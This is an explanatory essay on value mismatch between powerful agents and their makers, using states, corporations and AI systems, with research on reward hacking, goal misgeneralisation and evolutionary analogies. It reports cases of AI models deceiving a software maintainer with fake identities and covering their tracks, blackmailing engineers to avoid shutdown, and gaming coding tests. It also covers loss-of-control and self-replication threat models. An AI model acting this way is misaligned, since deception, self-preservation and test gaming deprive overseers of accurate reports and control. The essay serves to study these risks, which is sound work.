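# Value mismatch between powerful agents and their makers: shared origins, dependence and acceptance

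## Agents, goals and what a value mismatch is

A value mismatch is a difference between what an agent pursues for its own sake and what its makers, on reflection, want it to pursue. The idea applies to anything people build that acts with some independence, such as a government, a trading company or a computer program that books flights. A mismatch matters most when the agent is more powerful than its makers, because they may be unable to correct it. People have lived with states and large companies this powerful for centuries. AI systems are the newest case, and much of the recent writing is about them, where the mismatch is usually called "misalignment".

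This is more than an engineering problem for two reasons. States and companies are made up of people, and language models learn from human writing, so we might expect their goals to resemble human goals, or at least to seem to. People also come to need powerful agents, which may change what they are willing to tolerate from them.

### Agents and their goals

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent if it interacts with its environment and it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. In their example, a person walks straight up to a crosswalk, and a driver can predict the next few seconds far more easily by assuming that the person wants to cross than by analyzing how their legs move. The definition draws no sharp boundary between agents and other things. Under it, a robot is an agent while it is running and a piece of metal when someone recycles it for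 scrap.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a person may want to play the piano in the evening simply to play. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, and money is the usual example. A rough test is whether the agent would still pursue the thing if the further benefit disappeared. How far an agent will go for money or power depends on what else it values. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

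AI systems already behave in ways that fit the description of an instrumental goal. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that a system can adopt deception as a means without being programmed to deceive.

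Philosophers dispute whether language models have goals at all. Barandiaran and Almendros, as summarised by Fourie, conclude that current models are not agents, because they think an agent must maintain its own boundary and have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, as living things do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a more permissive standard from Goldstein and Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This standard is enough for most questions about mismatch, because a mismatch causes harm through the agent's actions.

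Experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), this requires an observer who sees everything and can design the test environments, and an agent that pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet those conditions. So an agent may have behaved just as its makers hoped while pursuing some other final goal that has happened to call for the same behaviour so far.

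### States and companies as made agents

The idea that people build agents larger than themselves is older than computing. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man", stronger than the natural men who made it for their protection. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extends this description to modern corporations. Hobbes also compared the state to a watch, and Runciman stresses that this is a modest comparison, because a watch does not think. Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own, and he thought groups tended to be stupider than their members. The state's advantage is that it coordinates many people to act on a scale no individual could manage, and it continues to do so whether the person in charge is clever or foolish.

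Runciman counts this independence from particular people as a benefit. Discussing the book in *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), he credits impersonal states and companies with much of modern prosperity and relative peace, partly because no one person can easily capture them. The same independence also worries him. A president who presses the nuclear button achieves nothing unless a large bureaucracy carries out the order. On a smaller scale, people leave meetings wondering how the decision came about, although they were in the room.

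Philosophers disagree about whether such a body has goals of its own or only those of its members. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine individual intentions into a corporate one. List (2021) holds that organised collectives such as corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents. Fourie reads this as a realist claim, meaning that nobody can make sense of what these bodies do without treating them as agents. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes a similar dispute among lawyers over whether a corporation exists only in contemplation of law or attains some independent reality and generates interests of its own.

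Velasquez's objection matters more for deciding whom to blame than for predicting what a company will do. A company can go on seeking profit after every founder who wanted something else has left, and this will affect its customers whether that goal is real or only "as-if". Companies are also hard to discipline. *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), a review of Runciman's book, repeats Edward Thurlow's eighteenth-century complaint that corporations have "neither bodies to be kicked, nor souls to be damned".

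But the comparison with AI is limited because states and companies act through people, who share human feelings and can refuse an order. Runciman grants that these bodies have never entirely escaped their human make-up and suspects that thinking machines may change that. Evidence about how people live with governments can therefore inform expectations about AI, but it may not fully apply to agents without human parts.

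### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first collect a huge amount of material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. They then pretrain the model to predict this mostly human text. Whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections to improve its predictions, and this continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns whatever patterns help with prediction, without anyone writing down what it should learn about grammar, chemistry or politeness.

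The result is a base model, which developers refine by further training. They may show it examples of the work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human ratings of the model's answers, or it may depend on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program works. Training with automatic checks has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and users then give it goals in ordinary language. Ratings and automatic checks are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the makers want, and they may not match it.

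### What counts as a mismatch, and how much of one

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends to pursue. Defining mismatch by what makers want *on reflection* sets a slightly stricter standard, because people can intend something and regret it once they see it carried out. Korinek and Balwit identify three ways this can go wrong: the makers may misjudge what they want, they may fail to convey it, or the agent may turn a well-conveyed goal into the wrong actions. Some failures of the third kind are simply incompetence. If a delivery company loses a parcel, for example, we needn't suppose it wanted to.

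A mismatch does not by itself mean that the makers have lost control. Uuk and colleagues note that sufficient safety measures might still control a system with unintended objectives.

Almost any agent will be mismatched to some degree. Thorstad imagines a system that slightly overvalues humans drinking green tea. Its goal is undesirable, strictly speaking, but not worrying. Thorstad defines two much stronger conditions. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent assigns significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than would be desirable. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so strongly that a feasible amount of success at it outweighs the disvalue of disempowering people.

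Some invented numbers show how these differ. Let *D* be how bad an agent considers disempowering people, and let *G* be the extra value, by its own values, that it could gain by doing so. If it cares about nothing else, it disempowers people when *G* is greater than *D*. Suppose the makers would want *D* to be 1,000.

- An agent for which *D* is only 5 underweights disempowerment, and a gain of 10 is enough to tempt it.
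- An agent for which *D* is the full 1,000, but which counts every extra cup of tea as worth 1 without limit, will go ahead if seizing control would bring about 2,000 more cups. (The humans are still there, drinking tea. They no longer have a say.)
- An agent with the same *D*, whose enthusiasm for tea tops out at 10, never goes ahead.

The last two agents may behave identically for years. They differ in how their liking for tea grows and in how much they can do, since *G* counts only gains within the agent's reach. A weak agent with swamping values may be harmless, but the same values become dangerous as it gains power. So the plentiful evidence of small mismatches does not settle whether severe ones are likely. Thorstad grants the small ones but thinks nobody has made an adequate case for severe ones.

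### Whose values count

An agent's makers often disagree with one another. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from *social alignment*, in which its goals fit those of society and take account of everyone affected. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply and Mark does not change course. The system's goals match Mark's but conflict with those of many other people.

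The difficulty is greater with states, because most citizens had no part in making the state they live under. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, another review of *The Handover*, Smith repeats Runciman's point that humanity is not a coherent political actor. Anyone claiming a mismatch therefore has to specify whose wishes the agent fails to match.

Disagreement among makers makes mild mismatches hard even to define, but it matters much less for severe ones. Korinek and Balwit accept that no one can construct a complete ranking of outcomes on society's behalf, but they think a partial ranking is possible and that an AI system can follow it in practice. People who disagree about taxes and religion can still agree to rank humanity's permanent disempowerment very low, although a few think AI ought to replace humanity.

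### Three meanings of "acceptable"

Calling an agent's goals acceptable can mean that they overlap with people's own goals, that people tolerate them, or that people endorse them. A smoker's goals overlap with a tobacco company's when both want the smoker to have another cigarette, but the smoker may, on reflection, wish to be rid of the desire and think badly of the company for feeding it. A person with no interest in newts may still endorse the goals of a trust that protects them.

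According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration, people tolerate only what they consider wrong or bad, and they do so because other reasons outweigh their objection in the circumstances. Without an objection, the attitude is indifference or affirmation. Endorsement here means judging an agent's goals to be good after informed reflection that the agent has not distorted.

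*Acceptance* is broader than any of these. It means not opposing an agent's goals, whether from agreement, habit, need or resignation, and an observer may not be able to tell which. A household that pays the city's only water company without complaint may approve of how the company is run, may have weighed its faults against its services, or may have stopped wanting what it cannot get, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. So a low level of protest is weak evidence of endorsement.

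### Four claims

The worry about powerful agents and the people who come to accept them combines four claims:

1. Powerful agents tend to acquire goals their makers did not intend.
2. A shared origin makes those goals similar to human ones, or makes them seem so.
3. Dependence on an agent makes people accept its goals.
4. Acceptance weakens resistance, meaning any attempt to refuse, change, limit or replace the agent.

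Each claim can be true without the next. An agent might learn from human beings and still acquire unintended goals that are obviously alien. Claim 2 also covers two possibilities, since real similarity would shrink the mismatch and a mere appearance of similarity would hide it. Even if the similarity is real, people might depend on the agent and still reject what it wants, just as needing a landlord can make tenants resent the landlord more. People who accept an agent's broad goals can also resist it effectively. For example, workers strike at companies whose products they believe in, and loyal citizens sue their state and vote out its governments.

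Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. They gave the same rating to goals that carry over wrongly to new situations and to the gaming of rewards, both of which bear directly on claim 1.

Their review covers *active* loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight. It leaves out the *passive* kind, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or face competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Dependence and acceptance matter most in the passive kind, which could happen even with an agent that never resisted correction.

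## How an agent comes to have goals its makers did not intend

An agent can acquire an unintended goal in at least four ways. Its makers may reward a stand-in for what they want. They may reward the right thing, but in such a narrow range of conditions that the agent learns a different goal that earned the same rewards. The agent may come to want something for its own sake that it used to want only as a means. Or its goals may change later, as it keeps learning or as people copy some agents and drop others. These ways overlap, and an observer often can't tell which one produced a given goal.

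### Rewarding a proxy

Makers use proxies because the things they care about are hard to measure. A proxy usually tracks the real aim well at first. As an agent gets better at raising the proxy, it becomes more likely to find a way that does nothing for the aim. In the 2000s, for example, the English government judged hospitals partly on whether they dealt with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Waiting times fell, but some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when patients came through the door.

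AI researchers call this reward hacking, and the best evidence of it comes from programming, where automatic tests supply much of the reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a short program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test would run one query that needs all three.

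The agents passed nearly all the visible tests and often did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps tended to be larger on larger programs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A programmer who builds every feature properly and then fails to make them work together may just lack the skill, though the lookup table is harder to explain that way. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if lack of skill caused much of the problem. But *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) counted exploitation directly and found that more capable agents did it more often. Its coding agents could see a public score for their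 work, while a private score measured how well the work really performed. They exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs. Both results make sense if skill reduces the gaps caused by incompetence but also makes shortcuts easier to find.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats reward hacking as a natural consequence of how developers train these models rather than a collection of isolated bugs. If that is right, developers won't get rid of it by fixing one test at a time. Still, an agent that games a test doesn't necessarily value passing tests for its own sake. It may be trying to pass only because the situation seems to require it.

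### A goal that fitted the training

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its reward is accurate. Suppose a delivery robot trains in an office where the post room always has a green door, and it earns a reward for each parcel it takes there. "Go to the post room" and "go to the green door" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the goal its makers intended. In a building where the canteen has the green door, the robot may take parcels there instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A better reward would not have prevented it, but training in more varied buildings might have.

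Something similar happened to the US Forest Service, which for much of the twentieth century tried to put out every wildfire quickly. When it adopted this goal, putting out fires and protecting forests seemed to be the same thing. But decades of suppression let dead wood and undergrowth build up, until putting out small fires made later fires worse. The agency kept the policy until the 1970s.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure of this kind in Anthropic's models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools, which had worked well enough for chat. The researchers considered whether some reward had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and whether training for other skills had spilled over. They concluded that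 the main cause was that, in situations safety training did not cover, the models fell back on what they had absorbed in pretraining. They treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader assessment. A plausible explanation is that many different goals could lead to the same refusal, and the reasons rule some of them out.

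This is mildly reassuring, because it means developers can correct a misgeneralised goal once they notice it. But such goals may become harder to notice. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on the test scenarios can make it pass them without making it behave much better elsewhere.

### When a means becomes an end

Wanting something for its own sake is simpler than wanting it as a means, which requires an agent to keep track of what the thing is for. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, but a squirrel hoards because it wants to, and needn't know that winter is coming. In a handful of studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forgot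 where they had put them. Beavers show the same lack of understanding. They plug holes where they hear running water, and ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

The squirrel never had the further goal. In a stricter version of this process, an agent starts with the further goal and loses it, like a person who saves for retirement and then can't bring themselves to spend anything.

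Evidence of this in AI systems is limited. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks in a sealed environment that contained no copy of the answers. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. The models may now search out of habit, whether or not it works, or searching may be a reasonable attempt when they cannot detect that the answer is missing. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to see whether the models keep searching after they learn that there is nothing to find.

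Self-preservation is the unintended goal that worries people most. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it still exists, so it could come to value its own survival after repeatedly benefiting from it. The blackmail tests don't establish that this has happened. A model may be acting out a familiar kind of story, which requires no lasting desire to survive, or it may be trying to survive only to finish its assigned task.

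Money is a more familiar example. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) recalls that OpenAI began as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return. By his account, it later sidelined its non-profit arm and joined a cutthroat race. OpenAI says it needs large sums of money to carry out its mission, so it could still be pursuing revenue only as a means to that end. Outsiders would learn more from seeing what the company did if the mission clearly required it to give up a great deal of revenue.

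### Drift and selection

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls changes in an AI system's goals as it adapts to a changing environment "goal drift", and compares them to the way people gain and lose goals over a lifetime. Selection, by contrast, can change a population without changing any of its members. It requires only that agents differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some leave more successors than others because of those differences.

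States provide a rough example. An empire that conquers its neighbours spreads its laws and ambitions, while a peaceful kingdom may disappear. The states that remain can therefore be more warlike than most of their subjects would like, even if no ruler became more warlike. Boudry counts this as a marginal case of selection, since empires don't have offspring in any clear sense.

A trait can pass from one AI model to the next through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training,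 the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Answers containing goblins were later found in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had the habit too, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

A badly chosen proxy produced the habit, the habit spread beyond the conditions that had rewarded it, and a later model seems to have inherited it. A fondness for goblins is hardly a goal, but the same process could give a model a worse trait, and most traits are harder to notice. Even here, OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

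Behaviour can also spread among agents without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat to pass it. When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

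The agents' goals may not have changed in these experiments; they may only have revised their view of what the rules allowed, as new employees learn from colleagues which company policies people actually follow. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, most of the effect disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Even so, a company's behavior can change a lot in this way without anyone's final goals changing.

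### Natural selection and what people want

Much of the debate about unintended goals relies on a single precedent, human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it shaped our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Yet hardly anyone's main aim is to have as many descendants as possible. People want sweet food, sex, status, friendship and many other things.

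Most of these wants once helped people reproduce. Sweetness was a sign of calories, sex led to children, and status brought food, allies and mates. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, selection could fairly easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system. Building in a concern for nutrition would have been much harder, because our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition.

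Then conditions changed. Factories began to produce food sweeter than any fruit, and contraception let people have sex without having children. People now delay or forgo having children to pursue careers that bring them status. They know why sex evolved but still use contraception. Similarly, an AI system might understand what its developers were trying to achieve without sharing that goal. However, there are more than eight billion people, so the mismatch has not prevented humans from reproducing very successfully so far.

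Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning. They argue that training resembles natural selection because it strengthens whatever happens to produce good results on the measured behaviour, and developers don't know what structures it is building. They expect an AI system's desires to be only weakly and indirectly connected to the aims of its training, as human desires are to reproduction. They regard love and friendship as precious by-products of a process that selected for something else, but they expect the desires that training gives an AI system to seem pointless to us. If the system were superintelligent, they think it would cause human extinction as a side effect of acting on those desires.

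Critics reply that natural selection had no foresight or wishes. A value mismatch requires makers who want something, so the human case supports only the narrower conclusion that a process that rewards one thing can produce an agent that wants another. Developers can also do much that selection could not. They can choose the training data, reward particular actions, examine the result and start again. They can test a model in unfamiliar situations before releasing it, whereas selection couldn't prepare people for contraception. This advantage is limited, however, since Anthropic and OpenAI both found the causes of the failures described above only after they had appeared in finished models.

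Other critics think we should compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. Genes build a brain that finds some things pleasant and others painful, and the brain learns from these rewards without genes adjusting each choice. On this view, natural selection corresponds to the whole field of AI research, which slowly discovers what kinds of training work, and a single training run corresponds to one person's upbringing. We should then compare people's values with what their brains reward, which they match much better than they match what natural selection favors. For example, children who enjoy company usually grow up to value their friends.

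People's goals don't perfectly match the rewards their brains learn from, however. Many people would refuse a drug that promised endless pleasure, because they care about their friends and not only about the pleasure of having them. The brain's rewards also came from a vast amount of trial and error, in which most of the failures died, while developers choose an AI system's rewards in months. Comparing AI training with human learning over a lifetime makes a severe mismatch seem less likely than comparing it with natural selection does, but neither comparison gives us a probability. The human case does show that training for one goal can produce an intelligent agent with other goals.

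### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI systems to domesticated animals. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among companies and armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems vary, that they form lines of descent and that the market keeps some and discards others, which is all that selection strictly requires. But the same is true of dogs, and most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which of them reproduce. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich think competition can even help. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safety.

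Someone using an AI system may never discover that it cut a corner, whereas passengers can see a crash. Domestication has proxy failures too. Breeders choose among the traits they can see, and those who bred bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raise a related objection in a 2026 paper on AI systems that can evolve. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, the researchers warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour traits that help a system escape. For example, if people delete most of the programs that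 copy themselves without permission, the remaining ones will tend to be the hardest to find. Such evolution could also be fast because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. But breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Both sides want people to keep control of AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. The two sides still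 disagree mostly about how likely people are to lose control.

Boudry also doubts that present systems have goals in the relevant sense. In Boudry's view, they want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and have no stake in their own survival. That may be right about survival, but the goblin habit is hard to reconcile with the claim about programming, because nobody programmed it. Answers that mentioned goblins scored well, some of those answers became training data, and the habit spread, even though OpenAI fully controlled the models' reproduction. Deciding which models to release evidently doesn't give developers control over every trait the models pass on.

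### Is value fragile?

Views differ on how much a small flaw in an agent's goals would matter. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that a future shaped by goals that lacked just one part of it might be worth almost nothing. Without our dislike of boredom, for instance, people might spend eternity repeating a single excellent experience. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, though he doesn't consider it conclusive. Two goals may rank ordinary options almost identically, but a very powerful agent searches a far larger set and picks the option that scores highest by its own goal. At such extremes the two rankings may diverge. The opposite view is that small differences in goals should make only small differences to outcomes.

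A small example shows when each view is right. Suppose the makers have 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, such as comfort and freedom. They value a division at √(*ab*), so neither good is worth anything to them without the other. Their best division is 5 units of each, which they value at 5.

Two agents each divide 10 units of resources between goods *a* and *b*, and both care slightly more about *a*. One maximises *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4. It moves resources to *a* until the proportional gain from a little more *a*, 0.6/*a*, equals the proportional loss from a little less *b*, 0.4/*b*. This happens at 6 units of *a* and 4 of *b*. The other maximises 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*. Each unit it moves from *b* to *a* adds 0.2 to its score, however little *b* remains, so it chooses 10 units of *a* and none of *b*.

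| Division (*a*, *b*) | Worth to the makers | Score by *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4 | Score by 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6, 4 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| 8, 2 | 4.00 | 4.59 | 5.60 |
| 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

The first agent's choice gives the makers 98% of the value they could have had, and the second agent's choice gives them none. Yet near an even division the two agents' scores are almost the same, so makers who tested them only there could easily conclude that both had nearly the right values.

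The outcome depends less on the size of the error in the weights than on whether the agent, like its makers, cares more about each good as it becomes scarcer. An agent that maximises *a*^0.9 × *b*^0.1 has the weights badly wrong, but it still chooses 9 of *a* and 1 of *b*, which is worth 3 to the makers. An agent that maximises 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* has the weights almost exactly right but chooses 10 and 0. An agent that leaves out *b* altogether, the kind of error in Yudkowsky's boredom example, also chooses 10 and 0. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's point that such examples are quite specific ways of being slightly different.

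The loss also depends on how much power the second agent has. If the makers let it move only one unit away from an even division, it chooses 6 and 4, and the loss is again 2%. What the makers value matters too. If they valued the simple average of *a* and *b*, then 10 and 0 would be worth 5 to them, the same as an even division.

So neither general claim is true. Value is fragile when the makers need several things at once, the agent treats one of them as replaceable or leaves it out, and nothing stops the agent from going to extremes. Otherwise a mismatch can do little harm. Carlsmith raises a further difficulty for the general claim that value is fragile, because the argument for it applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, and by this reasoning their values would ruin the future as surely as an alien machine's. Carlsmith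 thinks a great many people would do far better than that if they had such power. If so, differences between human values may usually be of the less harmful kind, and it matters whether an AI system that learns from people ends up differing from them in the way they differ from each other.

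## Whether a shared origin makes values similar

Agents can share an origin in several ways, each giving a different reason to expect them to want the same things. They may have inherited the same genes. Their ancestors may have faced similar selection pressures, which can produce similar traits in separate lineages, as when sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. They may share a culture's stories, laws and arguments. Or they may learn in similar ways, for example by imitating others and repeating whatever earned a reward.

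Shared genes and a shared cultural history count as a shared evolutionary origin, and similar learning counts as a shared developmental origin. People share all of these with each other, but only some of them with other agents.

| What people share with | Genes | Selection pressures | Culture | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Nearly all | Nearly the same | Some or most of it | Very similar |
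| Other mammals | Many | Partly similar | Almost none | Partly similar |
| Evolved aliens | None | Perhaps partly similar | None | Unknown |
| Language models | None | Different, since developers and users keep what is useful | A great deal, through text | Partly similar |

Chimpanzees and language models are almost opposites in what they share with us. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. Over nine months Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey many spoken requests, but never to talk. She had most of our genes and a human home, but took in little human culture. A language model has no genes, but it has taken in enough human culture to discuss Confucius. We therefore learn little from hearing that an agent "comes from us" unless we also know what it got from us.

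### What mammals have in common

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first part they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for these systems lie mostly below the cortex, which does much of our thinking. For instance, the panic system makes a young animal that has lost its mother miserable until it finds company again, and the care system makes looking after her young rewarding for the mother.

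On this view, people may disagree less than they seem to. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. Sarma and Hay suspect that some conflicts between cultures are of this kind.

They don't expect an AI system to have mammalian values by default. They accept the "orthogonality thesis", associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. They propose that developers give an AI system a rough, mammal-like set of starting values, which it would refine by observing people. They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it.

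The evidence for shared emotions is good, but shared emotions don't guarantee agreement. They include rage as well as care, and care is mainly for an animal's own young. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs he finds there. Agents can also fight because they have the same values, if each wants something for itself. Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and Charles V agreed perfectly, since they both wanted Milan. Agents that want very different things can get on well, as a gardener and a bee do. People need a powerful agent to care about *them*, and it could be capable of care without doing so.

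### The contingency of kindness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human kindness depended on a series of accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that our ancestors needed to predict each other's behaviour and, because their brains were alike, could do so by imagining being the other ape. Imagining and feeling were not fully separate, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI system has no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to build its model of people from scratch, and that model needn't make it feel anything.

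Cultural accidents mattered as well as biological ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they are equal before him, helped to end most slavery. They would like to believe that people would have reached the same conclusion without it, but doubt that history supports this. They would be sad, though not shocked, to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. Even so, they think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI system trained to predict text and solve artificial problems.

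The story about empathy is a guess, as they acknowledge, and the real history was probably more complicated. If the story is right, it gives us good reason to doubt that another species would arrive at our values independently, but weaker reason to doubt that a learner could copy them from us. People can learn French without repeating the Roman conquest of Gaul, and many people today believe in human equality without having held the religious beliefs that spread the idea.

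Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that culture shaped us as it did because of how it interacted with our particular brains, so we can't raise an AI system like a child and expect a good citizen. Gua's case gives this some support. It is less clear how the argument applies to language models, which have learned far more from human culture than any chimpanzee has, with a much less humanlike brain. They clearly understand kindness well enough to describe it, advise on it and write stories about it, but this doesn't establish that they are kind.

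### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also argues from evolution but is more optimistic. Living things die unless they keep finding food and repairing themselves, and Heylighen thinks this is where values come from, along with selfishness and the desire to dominate rivals. An AI system doesn't maintain itself, and people keep it if it is useful to them, so it has no reason to develop such desires and is more likely to be sycophantic. It does pick up preferences from human writing, because predicting what people write requires a good sense of what they approve of. Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences" to distinguish them from the inherent values of a living thing.

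Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that intelligence can't work without values. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. There are 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all, so any intelligent system needs a way to ignore nearly all the possibilities. Animals do this with values, which direct their attention to food and danger. Language models do it by choosing words that people would plausibly write next. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", because that's how people continue it. Heylighen argues that a model therefore learns what is acceptable as it learns what is plausible.

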